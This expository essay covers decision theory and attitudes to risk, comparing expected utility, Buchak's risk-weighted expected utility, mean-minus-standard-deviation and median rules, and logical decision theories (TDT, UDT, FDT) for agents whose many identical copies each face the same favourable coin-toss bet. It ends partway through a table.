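# Logical decision theories and risk: how agents with many correlated instances treat repeated bets

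## A favourable bet, and why an agent might refuse it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Most of the field deals with one agent making one choice, and a long-running dispute about risk is whether that agent may turn down an option that is good on average because its possible results vary too widely. Under logical decision theories, a more recent family of proposals, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, and so chooses for all its copies at once. If that is the right way to choose, the agent may need to reconsider a bet that seems too risky for one agent alone, since it is in effect deciding whether all its copies take the bet.

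The standard bet is a coin toss that pays $200 on one side and costs $100 on the other. It gains $50 on average, but many people would refuse it. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalled offering this bet to colleagues at lunch, one of whom refused a single toss but was willing to play a hundred. Suppose an agent that refuses the bet has many copies that reason exactly as it does, and each copy is offered the same bet on its own coin. Should the agent still refuse?

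### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a bet is the probability-weighted average of the quantity at stake. For the standard bet, that is ½ × 200 + ½ × (−100) = 50 dollars. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, so it takes the standard bet. A risk-averse agent also considers spread, and sometimes prefers an option with an equal or lower expected value because its outcomes are less spread out. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes of the standard bet are 150 dollars from the mean, so its standard deviation is 150 dollars.

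Expected utility is a different average. Each outcome x first receives a number u(x), its utility, and the agent then averages those numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The utility function u need not be linear, so an agent can maximise expected utility without maximising expected value. Hayden Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) gives an example with lives instead of dollars. One option saves one person for certain, and the other has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 38/37 lives saved. But if utility is the square root of the number saved, the gamble's expected utility is only about 0.17, compared with 1 for the certain rescue.

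Why should an agent rank options by expected utility at all? The best-known answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered preferences among lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each. They laid down four axioms, given here in the form used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022):

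- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the agent finds A at least as good as B if and only if it finds "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero.

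They proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it ranked lotteries by expected utility. The agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the zero point and the unit, which are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The argument for maximizing expected utility depends mostly on the independence axiom, which generalises the reasoning in a simple example from Benya Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). A player bets on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet earns $1. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will cancel the game and send the player a book instead. A player who would bet heads if the game were certain to go ahead should surely bet heads here too, because heads is better if the game goes ahead and the bet makes no difference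 if the organiser cancels it.

Still, many people break the axiom for some stakes. The economist Maurice Allais posed two choices. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, most people choose the first. Offered $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most choose the certain $1 million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first preference requires 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ to be greater than 0.11u₁ and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function is consistent with both.

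A defender of the axiom can reply that winning nothing after giving up a certain million brings regret, and so is worse than winning nothing without having given anything up. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the lecture notes *Risk* that this reply does not always work, because someone near death may have the same preferences about a draw that will be held after they die, for the benefit of children who will never hear of it. The defender can also count the riskiness of the choice as part of the outcome. But if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the axiom might not rule out any preferences, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to James Dreier. The axiom is still disputed. Fallenstein holds that an agent needs independence to steer the future in a consistent direction, while the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop the axiom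 without becoming irrational or open to exploitation.

### Four ways to refuse the bet

An agent can refuse the standard bet and still satisfy all four axioms if its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, the agent refuses the bet when its wealth is below $200 and accepts it when its wealth is above $200. With the exponential function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/c), where x is the gain or loss and a smaller c means more aversion to risk, the choice does not depend on wealth. The agent refuses whenever c is below about $208. At c = $100, for example, the bet has an expected utility of −0.43, against 0 for refusing.

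If an agent with an exponential utility function refuses the standard bet, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved more generally that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. A curved utility function is therefore a poor explanation of why a person of ordinary means refuses a $100 bet.

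Concave utility may also be the wrong kind of explanation. Consider two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so it is worth nothing to her, and a concave utility function describes her preference correctly. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but objects to the gamble itself because he wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Several theories of choice are meant to represent his attitude, and they do so by giving up the independence axiom.

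The simplest ranks a bet by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

V = mean − k × (standard deviation)

Allais proposed a rule of this kind in 1953, which corrects expected utility for the spread and skewness of the results. An agent with k = 1 values the standard bet at 50 − 150 = −100 and refuses it. The rule's main attraction is its easy arithmetic, but it is a crude model of prudence. An agent with k = 1 values every even-chance bet at exactly its worse result, however good the better result is. The rule does worse still with a free lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of paying $100. The ticket's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so the agent values it at −20 and would pay to avoid receiving it. This also violates independence, because the agent prefers $100 to nothing but prefers nothing to a 10% chance of $100.

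Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, does not have this fault. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from another way to add up an expected utility. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best. Begin with the utility of the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. So far this is only ordinary expected utility in a different order. REU passes each of those probabilities through a risk function r before multiplying:

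REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, REU is the same as expected utility. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, the agent gives less than proportional weight to gains that come only in the luckier cases. Take r(p) = p² and let utility be linear in dollars. The worst result of the standard bet is −100, and the step up to 200 is worth 300 with probability ½, so

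REU = −100 + (½)² × 300 = −25

and the agent refuses. With linear utility it would refuse for any r that gives an even chance a weight below one third. The free lottery ticket, on the other hand, is worth 0 + (0.1)² × 100 = 1 dollar to it, a small sum but a positive one.

In Buchak's own example, a worker can keep a dull, stable job with utility 4 or join a start-up whose possible results have utilities 1, 4, 6 and 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's. With r(p) = p², its value falls to 3.10, so the worker keeps the job. The theory can also reproduce Allais's choices, for instance with r(p) = p² and a square-root utility function. Kenny Easwaran (2026) extends the theory in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

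Finally, an agent could rank bets by their median result, which it is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. On an even coin, every number between −100 and 200 is a median, so the agent needs a convention for choosing one. If it takes the lowest, the standard bet is worth −100 and the agent refuses it. Samuelson discussed a similar rule, which is to pick whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. When the alternative is not to bet, the two rules agree, since both favour a bet exactly when the chance of gaining is above one half. Samuelson's objection, which applies to both rules, is that they favour a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept. The median does not really measure caution, because it ignores how bad the worse half of the results is and how good the better half is.

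Agents that follow the median, the mean less a multiple of the standard deviation, or REU with a curved r all break independence. Such an agent recovers expected-utility behaviour if it ends up choosing as if it ranked options by the mean of a given quantity, although its own rule is different. Stuart Armstrong (2009) notes in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* that one must fix the utility function in advance, because mean and spread must be measured in some quantity. That quantity might be dollars, lives or some utility function of either. By contrast, an agent with a concave utility function is already maximising expected utility when it refuses the standard bet, so the only open question is whether it would come to choose by expected dollars.

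### Correlated choices and correlated outcomes

Whether the copies matter depends on how the agent should regard its own choice. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor has put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

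Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act using probabilities conditional on the agent performing it, so they count what the act reveals about things it cannot affect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so they take one. Causal decision theorists count only what the act might bring about. Whether or not the money is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so they take both. They reply to evidential theorists that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

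The theories also disagree in cases without a predictor. In one such case, two people who think exactly alike are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each also knows that the other will almost certainly make the same choice. Copies who are offered the standard bet are in a similar position. A causal decision theorist among them treats the other copies' choices as fixed, so it considers only one bet and refuses it as before. An evidential decision theorist treats accepting as strong evidence that the others accept, so it compares a great many bets with none. An agent that follows a logical decision theory makes the same comparison, but does so because one procedure produces all the choices.

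These choices are correlated, meaning that one copy's decision settles or indicates what the others do. Outcomes are correlated when the bets tend to be won or lost together, as they would if a single coin decided every copy's bet. The case for accepting requires correlated choices and mostly uncorrelated outcomes. An example with two copies shows why. Suppose that both accept and that the agent cares about their total winnings. The table gives the value in dollars that each kind of agent puts on the total. For exponential utility, this is the sure sum that the agent would find exactly as good.

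| Agent's rule | One bet | Two bets, separate coins | Two bets, one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −100 | −112 | −200 |
| REU with r(p) = p², linear utility | −25 | −12.50 | −50 |
| Median (lowest) | −100 | 100 | −200 |
| Exponential utility, c = $100 | −35.50 | −71 | −131 |

Two bets on the same coin are the standard bet at double the stakes, so every agent that refused the standard bet has more reason to refuse. If the bets are on separate coins, both lose only one time in four, and the agent that goes by the median now accepts. The REU agent still refuses, but by half the margin, and the agent that subtracts a standard deviation values each bet at minus 56 dollars instead of minus 100. The agent with exponential utility sees no such improvement, because it considers two separate bets exactly twice as bad as one.

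Actual cases may lie somewhere between one coin and many. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one life for certain and trying a method with an even chance of saving three. If the method works, that may be a sign that it is a good method and will tend to work for everyone else who tries it. If it fails, it may fail for them all.

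## How logical decision theories choose for every instance at once

A copy offered the standard bet could compare taking one bet with taking none, or taking many bets with taking none. Which comparison it should make depends on what it supposes would be different if it chose differently. Causal, evidential and logical decision theories all require an agent to imagine one situation for each of its options and compare them, but the theories differ in how the agent constructs those situations. Under a logical decision theory, the agent imagines its reasoning reaching a different conclusion, which also changes every act that follows from that reasoning, wherever the reasoning takes place. Each occurrence of the reasoning is an instance of the agent's decision procedure, whether it occurs in a copy in another room or in an exact simulation of the agent on someone's computer.

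Arbital's online reference entry *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the rule as "choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm". Several theories try to make this rule exact, the best known being timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). None is clearly better than the others in every respect. All of them recommend cooperating with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the simplest case where they differ from causal decision theory.

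### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose the two like-minded people in separate rooms are agents that run the same deterministic procedure and know that they do. Each can either cooperate or defect, which means not cooperating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.

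A causal agent assigns probability p to the other agent cooperating. Its own act has no effect in the other room, so it uses the same p whichever act it is considering. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and they get 1 each.

Many decision theorists accept this result. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation gives weight to outcomes in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Two runs of the same deterministic procedure on the same information must make the same choice, so either both agents cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. A purely selfish agent that compares only these two outcomes will cooperate. Cooperating can still be better when the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice 90% of the time,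 cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

They also point out that a causal agent's advice to itself changes with time. If it can rewrite its own program before being copied, it will choose to become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If the same opportunity comes after the copying, the agent declines it, even though its preferences are the same, because it now regards the other program as something it cannot affect.

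### Timeless decision theory

Causal decision theorists often represent a choice with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To assess an act, the agent changes the node for that act, recomputes everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) keeps this method but adds a new kind of node.

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are working on the same multiplication. Someone who knows the exact design of both machines and the exact keystrokes, but has not done the multiplication, cannot tell what either display will show but is sure that the two will agree. A graph of physical events cannot account for this, because the person already knows all the relevant physical causes and their uncertainty about the two displays is still correlated. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown answer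 to the abstract calculation, with an arrow to each display.

A decision gets the same treatment. The agent's reasoning is a computation, and the agent does not know its result before finishing it. The graph has a node for that result, with an arrow to the act of every instance. To assess cooperation, the agent sets this node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows, so both prisoners cooperate in the situation it imagines. In the post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the formula for the value of an option has the same form as the causal one, with a different supposition inside the probability:

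Causal: sum over outcomes o of U(o) × P(if I did a, o would result)

Timeless: sum over outcomes o of U(o) × P(if this computation yielded a, o would result)

Yudkowsky argues that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent in a large class of problems if they could. Arbital notes that the method may not be able to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. That is enough for identical agents considering identical bets.

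### Updateless decision theory

While Yudkowsky's full account was still unpublished, Wei Dai proposed a theory with similar aims. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine in various places. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that calls S with that input receives Y. Any program logically equivalent to S must also return Y on that input. The agent finds every place where S or an equivalent program runs and chooses the output that leads to the best run of the whole world program. If it does not know which program describes its world, it considers a list of candidates.

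Under UDT, an agent also doesn't update on evidence as agents usually do, by discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. In one of the post's examples, the agent has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent can hand over its $100. On tails, a predictor gives it $10,000 if it would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it sees paying only as a loss of $100. Dai's agent still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half after seeing heads. If the predictor is accurate, an agent that pays on heads ends up with ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 dollars on average and an agent that refuses ends up with 100, so Dai's agent pays.

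The original version of UDT had a fault, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with another coin. The agent sees how the coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. This version of UDT picks the best output for the input it actually received. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 after tails, it chooses $10 after heads to match.

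Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a policy, which is a rule giving an action for every observation the agent might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, before looking at any input, and then returns f*(X) when it receives X. In the coin example it always takes $20.

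This matters for repeated bets because instances of one agent rarely have exactly the same information. Suppose each of ten copies learns its own room number. An agent that chooses only for "room 3" then has to guess what it would do in the other rooms, and if it guesses that it would refuse there, it may refuse in room 3 too. An agent that chooses policies can consider "accept, whatever the room number" as a single option.

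### Functional decision theory

FDT is the most recent of the three. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes it as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT, and according to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, it has replaced TDT. Research on UDT has continued separately. For instance, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

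The main new idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) is subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems have this relation when they compute the same function, because both would behave differently if the function's output were different. Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 are related in this way even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

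FDT differs from evidential decision theory on this point. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent that regards smoking as a sign of the lesion abstains. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function and its presence does not depend on the function's output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent, so the prediction does depend on that function, and an FDT agent takes one box. Evidential and FDT agents still usually agree about copies of themselves.

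Yudkowsky and Soares state the causal and functional rules in parallel:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. "Argmaxₐ" selects the option a that maximizes the expression after it. The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recomputes whatever depends on that variable, and leaves everything else unchanged.

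A causal agent applies the operator to ACT, its own physical act. An FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision function, so everything that depends on that output changes together. The variable has the same name as the procedure now running, but this is not viciously circular, because the agent can represent the result of its reasoning with a variable before it knows the result.

The rules also treat the observation x differently. A causal agent conditions on x in the usual way. In the FDT formula, x helps specify which variable the agent sets, so an agent that observed y instead would set the function's output for input y. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT 1.1, and Arbital gives the formula in that form.

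Nobody has a general method for finding out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. The theory's proponents acknowledge this, and Schwarz criticizes the theory for it. But with n exact copies of an agent, the graph is easy to draw, with one node for the function and an arrow from it to each of the n acts.

### The standard bet with n instances

TDT, UDT and FDT are all expected-utility theories as their inventors present them. Yudkowsky and Soares even use dollars as units of utility, so their agents have no aversion to spread in these amounts. Combining such a theory with a risk-averse rule is therefore an adaptation, but it is a fairly natural one. A decision theory has to settle which possible results, with which probabilities, go with each option. It also has to settle how to rank the options once those probabilities are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares, following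 the philosopher James Joyce, hold that causal, evidential and functional theories disagree only about the former. Dai describes the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a "temporary placeholder". One can therefore keep the functional way of finding the probabilities and rank the results by some other rule, at the price of the independence axiom:

value of a = the agent's rule for risk, applied to total winnings given do(output of the function = a)

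Suppose n instances each face a standard bet on a separate coin, and each values the total winnings of all n. (Why an instance should care about the total is a separate question.) The agent sets the output of its function to "accept" or "refuse", and all n instances act on that output. The coins do not depend on the function, so each remains fair. The agent is therefore choosing between accepting all n bets and refusing them all, for a total of zero.

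The mean of n bets is 50n. For independent bets it is the variances, the squares of the standard deviations, that add up. The total variance is n × 150², so the standard deviation is 150√n. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean gives the whole set of bets the value

V(n) = 50n − 150√n = 50√n × (√n − 3)

This is negative when √n is below 3, so the agent refuses with eight instances or fewer, is indifferent with nine, and accepts with ten or more.

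| Instances | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | −100 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 212 | −112 | −12.50 |
| 3 | 150 | 260 | −110 | 9.38 |
| 8 | 400 | 424 | −24 | 164 |
| 9 | 450 | 450 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 500 | 474 | 26 | 236 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 4,155 |

This agent likes two bets even less than one, and the total starts to improve only with the third. The number of instances it needs rises quickly with its aversion to risk. An agent that subtracts k standard deviations accepts when n is greater than 9k², so one with k = 2 needs more than 36 instances and one with k = 3 needs more than 81.

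The REU agent, with r(p) = p² and utility linear in dollars, needs only three. Three bets have four possible totals: −300, 0, 300 and 600 dollars. The chance of getting at least 0 is 7/8, the chance of at least 300 is 1/2 and the chance of 600 is 1/8. Each step up is worth 300, so

REU = −300 + 300 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] = −300 + 309.375 = 9.375

If p is the chance that a gamble pays at least some amount, p² is the chance that two independent tries both pay at least that amount. An agent with r(p) = p² therefore values a gamble at the average payoff of the worse of two tries, which equals the mean minus half the average gap between the tries. For a large number n of standard bets, this deduction is about 85√n, while the other agent deducts 150√n. The mean grows in proportion to n and both deductions only in proportion to √n, so the mean eventually exceeds either deduction.

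### Causal agents with the same values

A group of causal agents could have the same values as these agents. Each would care about the total of all n bets and rank totals by the mean minus one standard deviation. The only difference is that each would take the others' choices as fixed.

If m of the others accept, the agent's own bet adds 50 to the mean and raises the standard deviation from 150√m to 150√(m + 1). The agent accepts if

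150 × (√(m + 1) − √m) < 50

An instance's bet adds 150 to the standard deviation if no other instance accepts, and about 62 if one other does. Both are more than the 50 it gains, so it refuses. If two others accept, its bet adds about 48, which is less than the gain, so it accepts. The added risk keeps falling as more instances accept, and is about 24 when nine others do.

The group can therefore settle into everyone refusing, whatever its size, or everyone accepting, if it has at least three agents. In either case, no agent has a reason to change. A mix of the two is unstable, because an agent will keep accepting only if at least two others accept, and that is enough to make any agent who is refusing switch.

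With ten or more agents, all of them may keep refusing the bet even though each would prefer that everyone accept. A hundred agents could give up a total that each of them values at 3,500 dollars. With three to eight agents, all of them may instead keep accepting, even though each would prefer that nobody had.

With eight agents, seven bets are worth about −47 dollars and eight are worth about −24, so each agent correctly concludes that its own bet improves the total by about 23 dollars. The eight bets together still lose money, even though eight improvements of that size would add up to more than 180 dollars. This happens because each agent measures its own bet against seven others already in place, and none of them counts the loss from the first few. Votes raise a similar difficulty. In Arbital's example, if a candidate wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of the 8,001 voters can claim to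 have decided the election, but if the result is 8,003 to 8,000, none of the winner's voters can.

A logical agent avoids both mistakes because it compares the patterns as wholes. It would do no better here if it could have some rooms accept and others refuse, because V first falls and then rises as the number of accepted bets grows from zero. The best number to accept is therefore always none or all of them.

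Causal REU agents can go wrong in the same way in smaller groups. Each will accept if just one other does, because a second bet raises the total value from −25 to −12.50. Two agents may therefore both accept when they would prefer that neither did, and three or more may all refuse when they would prefer that all accepted.

Agents that all value the same total face a coordination problem, unlike agents in the prisoner's dilemma, whose interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent defects whatever it expects the other to do. When agents share a goal in this way, neither act is better regardless of what the others do, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. A causal agent that would refuse the standard bet by itself may expect its copies to refuse, and that expectation gives it a reason to refuse as well.

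Sometimes a causal agent's expectations about its own choice are unstable. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Levinstein, describes a problem in which Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the city he predicted. A causal agent that becomes sure which city it will choose has a reason to choose the other. With the bets, by contrast, a causal agent can settle on an accurate view of what everyone will do and still be part of the worse pattern.

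A defender of causal decision theory can answer that the agents should communicate or agree on a plan in advance. Either might well work, since they all want the same thing. A causal agent that could bind its future copies before being copied would also compare n bets with none, just as it would arrange to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But copies already in separate rooms, with no plan and no way to communicate, can rely only on their expectations about what the others will do.

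The two kinds of agent can differ in this example only because the value of one bet depends on how many others there are. An agent that maximizes the expected total accepts under either theory. An agent with exponential utility that would refuse a single bet also refuses under either theory, however many instances there are.

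## The case that many bets restore expected-value behaviour

The agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean refuses the standard bet alone but accepts it with ten instances, and the REU agent changes its answer at three. Those thresholds are specific to two rules, and an agent with some other attitude to risk might refuse any number of bets. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong proves more generally that an agent that rejects the independence axiom will still choose almost as an expected-value maximiser would, if it faces enough independent bets and meets two conditions. His agent has no copies, and n is the number of choices it makes in its life.

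### Two conditions in place of independence

Armstrong keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, drops independence, and asks how much of expected-utility behaviour remains. In a later post, *Money pumping* (2009), he defends the axiom itself. He shows there that a trader can lead an agent without it through a series of exchanges, none of which the agent minds, and leave it exactly where it would have been without trading, less the fees. But an agent that sees the series coming can decline to start, and many choices give no trader the opportunity. The argument from many bets needs no such trader. In place of independence, Armstrong puts two conditions:

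- Narrowness: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every μ > 0, the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ to a sure gain of (1 − ε)μ.
- No love of risk: the agent never prefers a lottery with mean μ > 0 to a sure gain of μ.

Narrowness means that the agent's discount for risk shrinks to zero as the spread becomes small relative to the mean. For the agent that subtracts one standard deviation, δ can equal ε, so a lottery with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation below $50 is worth more than $950 to it. The REU agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility also satisfies narrowness, because it never deducts more than about 0.58 standard deviations.

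Both conditions depend on the scale that Armstrong fixes in advance. His example is a 99.999% chance of £1. This is nearly a sure thing in pounds, but the same lottery is extremely spread out if an agent assigns a utility of one to £1 and minus ten billion to getting nothing. One reader asked why an agent that has given up the axiom should care about a scale, since von Neumann and Morgenstern needed the axiom to derive one. Armstrong replied that his result concerns the "expected" in expected utility, not the "utility". An agent will approach maximising expected dollars if it measures outcomes in dollars, or expected lives if it measures them in lives, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale.

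Narrowness is also a stronger condition than it seems, because a single δ has to work for gains of every size. An agent with exponential utility fails this condition when outcomes are measured in dollars. The total of 100 standard bets on separate coins has a standard deviation equal to 30% of its mean, which falls to 3% for 10,000 bets. Yet at c = $100 the agent still values the total at minus $35.50 per bet, however many bets there are. Armstrong's argument excludes such agents from the start, so it gives this agent no reason to change.

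### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent will choose whether to accept each of n independent lotteries, all with the same mean β > 0 and with standard deviations below some fixed K. Armstrong proved that, for any ε > 0, the agent must accept more than a fraction 1 − ε of them if n is large enough.

1. Let Y be the total from accepting everything. Its mean is nβ. The lotteries are independent, so their variances add up to less than nK², and the standard deviation of Y is below K√n.
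2. Take the δ that narrowness supplies for the chosen ε. Once √n exceeds K/(δβ), the standard deviation of Y is below δ times its mean, so the agent prefers Y to a sure gain of (1 − ε)nβ.
3. Suppose the agent instead refuses a fraction ε or more. The lotteries it keeps have a total mean of at most (1 − ε)nβ. As the agent does not love risk, it finds them no better than a sure gain of that amount.
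4. The agent therefore prefers accepting everything to any selection that leaves out so much, and it must accept more than a fraction 1 − ε.

The proof depends on the mean of the total growing in proportion to the number of bets, n, while the standard deviation grows at most in proportion to √n. If one coin decided every bet, the total would have a mean of 50n dollars and a standard deviation of 150n dollars. The standard deviation would be three times the mean for any n, so the distribution would never become narrow relative to its mean, as the proof requires.

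For the standard bet and the agent that subtracts one standard deviation, the proof requires √n to exceed 3/ε. Setting ε = 0.1, the agent is sure to accept more than 90% of the bets when there are over 900 of them. It actually accepts all of them when there are at least ten. The guarantee is loose because it has to cover every rule that meets the conditions. The required number of bets rises with the square of K/β, so bets whose spread is a hundred times their mean require ten thousand times as many repetitions as bets whose spread equals their mean.

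Armstrong extends the theorem to lotteries with different means, all above some β. The agent must then accept lotteries whose means add up to more than a fraction 1 − ε of the total for all the lotteries offered. He calls the reasoning "a poor man's version of the central limit theorem" and thinks others may have found it before him.

The theorem constrains the agent's choices as a set. An agent that must accept more than 90% of a thousand bets may still refuse any particular one, and if the means differ it may refuse a great many small ones. But it can no longer judge each bet as if there were no others. Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, illustrates this mistake. A medical team with $10,000 can buy a painkiller that always works, at $2.04 a dose, or one that works half the time, at $1 a dose. The reliable drug helps about 4,900 people. The cheap one helps 5,000 on average,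 with only about a 2% chance of helping fewer than the reliable one. Then the team receives another $51. Considered separately, this money would help 25 people if spent on the reliable drug, or 25.5 on average if spent on the cheap one, with about a 40% chance that the cheap drug does worse. A cautious director might therefore spend the $51 on the reliable drug, even though a director who had started with the full $10,051 would have spent all of it on the cheap one.

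Insurance shows where the constraint is weaker. Armstrong expects the kind of agent he describes to insure its health but not its household appliances. Both policies cost more than they pay out on average, but a broken washing machine is one of many small losses in a lifetime, while a serious illness is too large and too rare for the agent's other luck to offset. In his later post *In conclusion* (2009), he likewise recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, but regards it as "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity" where an agent has no prospect of combining enough decisions to narrow the distribution.

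### Why the median approaches the mean

An agent that ranks options by their median result satisfies the narrowness condition but is risk-loving in Armstrong's sense, so the theorem does not cover it. For example, a 60% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of $60 and a median of $100, so this agent prefers it to a sure $60 or even a sure $99. *Median utility rather than mean?* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a separate argument that covers an agent who chooses a single policy for its whole life by highest median.

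The argument relies on the fact that the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The distance between the mean and the median is at most the average distance of the outcomes from the median. No point has a smaller average distance from the outcomes than the median, so the outcomes' average distance from the median is at most their average distance from the mean, which is never more than the standard deviation.

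Now let A be the policy with the highest median and B the policy with the highest mean. The mean of A is at least its median minus its standard deviation. Its median is at least as high as B's, which is at least B's mean minus B's standard deviation. Hence

mean(A) ≥ mean(B) − SD(A) − SD(B)

If an agent chooses the policy with the highest median total payoff instead of the one with the highest mean, it gives up at most the sum of the two policies' standard deviations in expected value. With n independent bets of a fixed size, this loss grows at most in proportion to √n, while the highest available mean grows in proportion to n.

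The standard bet has an even chance of winning, so the median of a single bet depends on convention. A slightly worse bet, which wins $200 with probability 40% and loses $100 with probability 60%, avoids this problem. Its mean is $20 and its standard deviation is about $147. Its median is a loss of $100, so an agent that goes by the median refuses a single bet. The medians for larger numbers of bets, in dollars, are as follows.

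| Bets accepted | Mean total | Standard deviation | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
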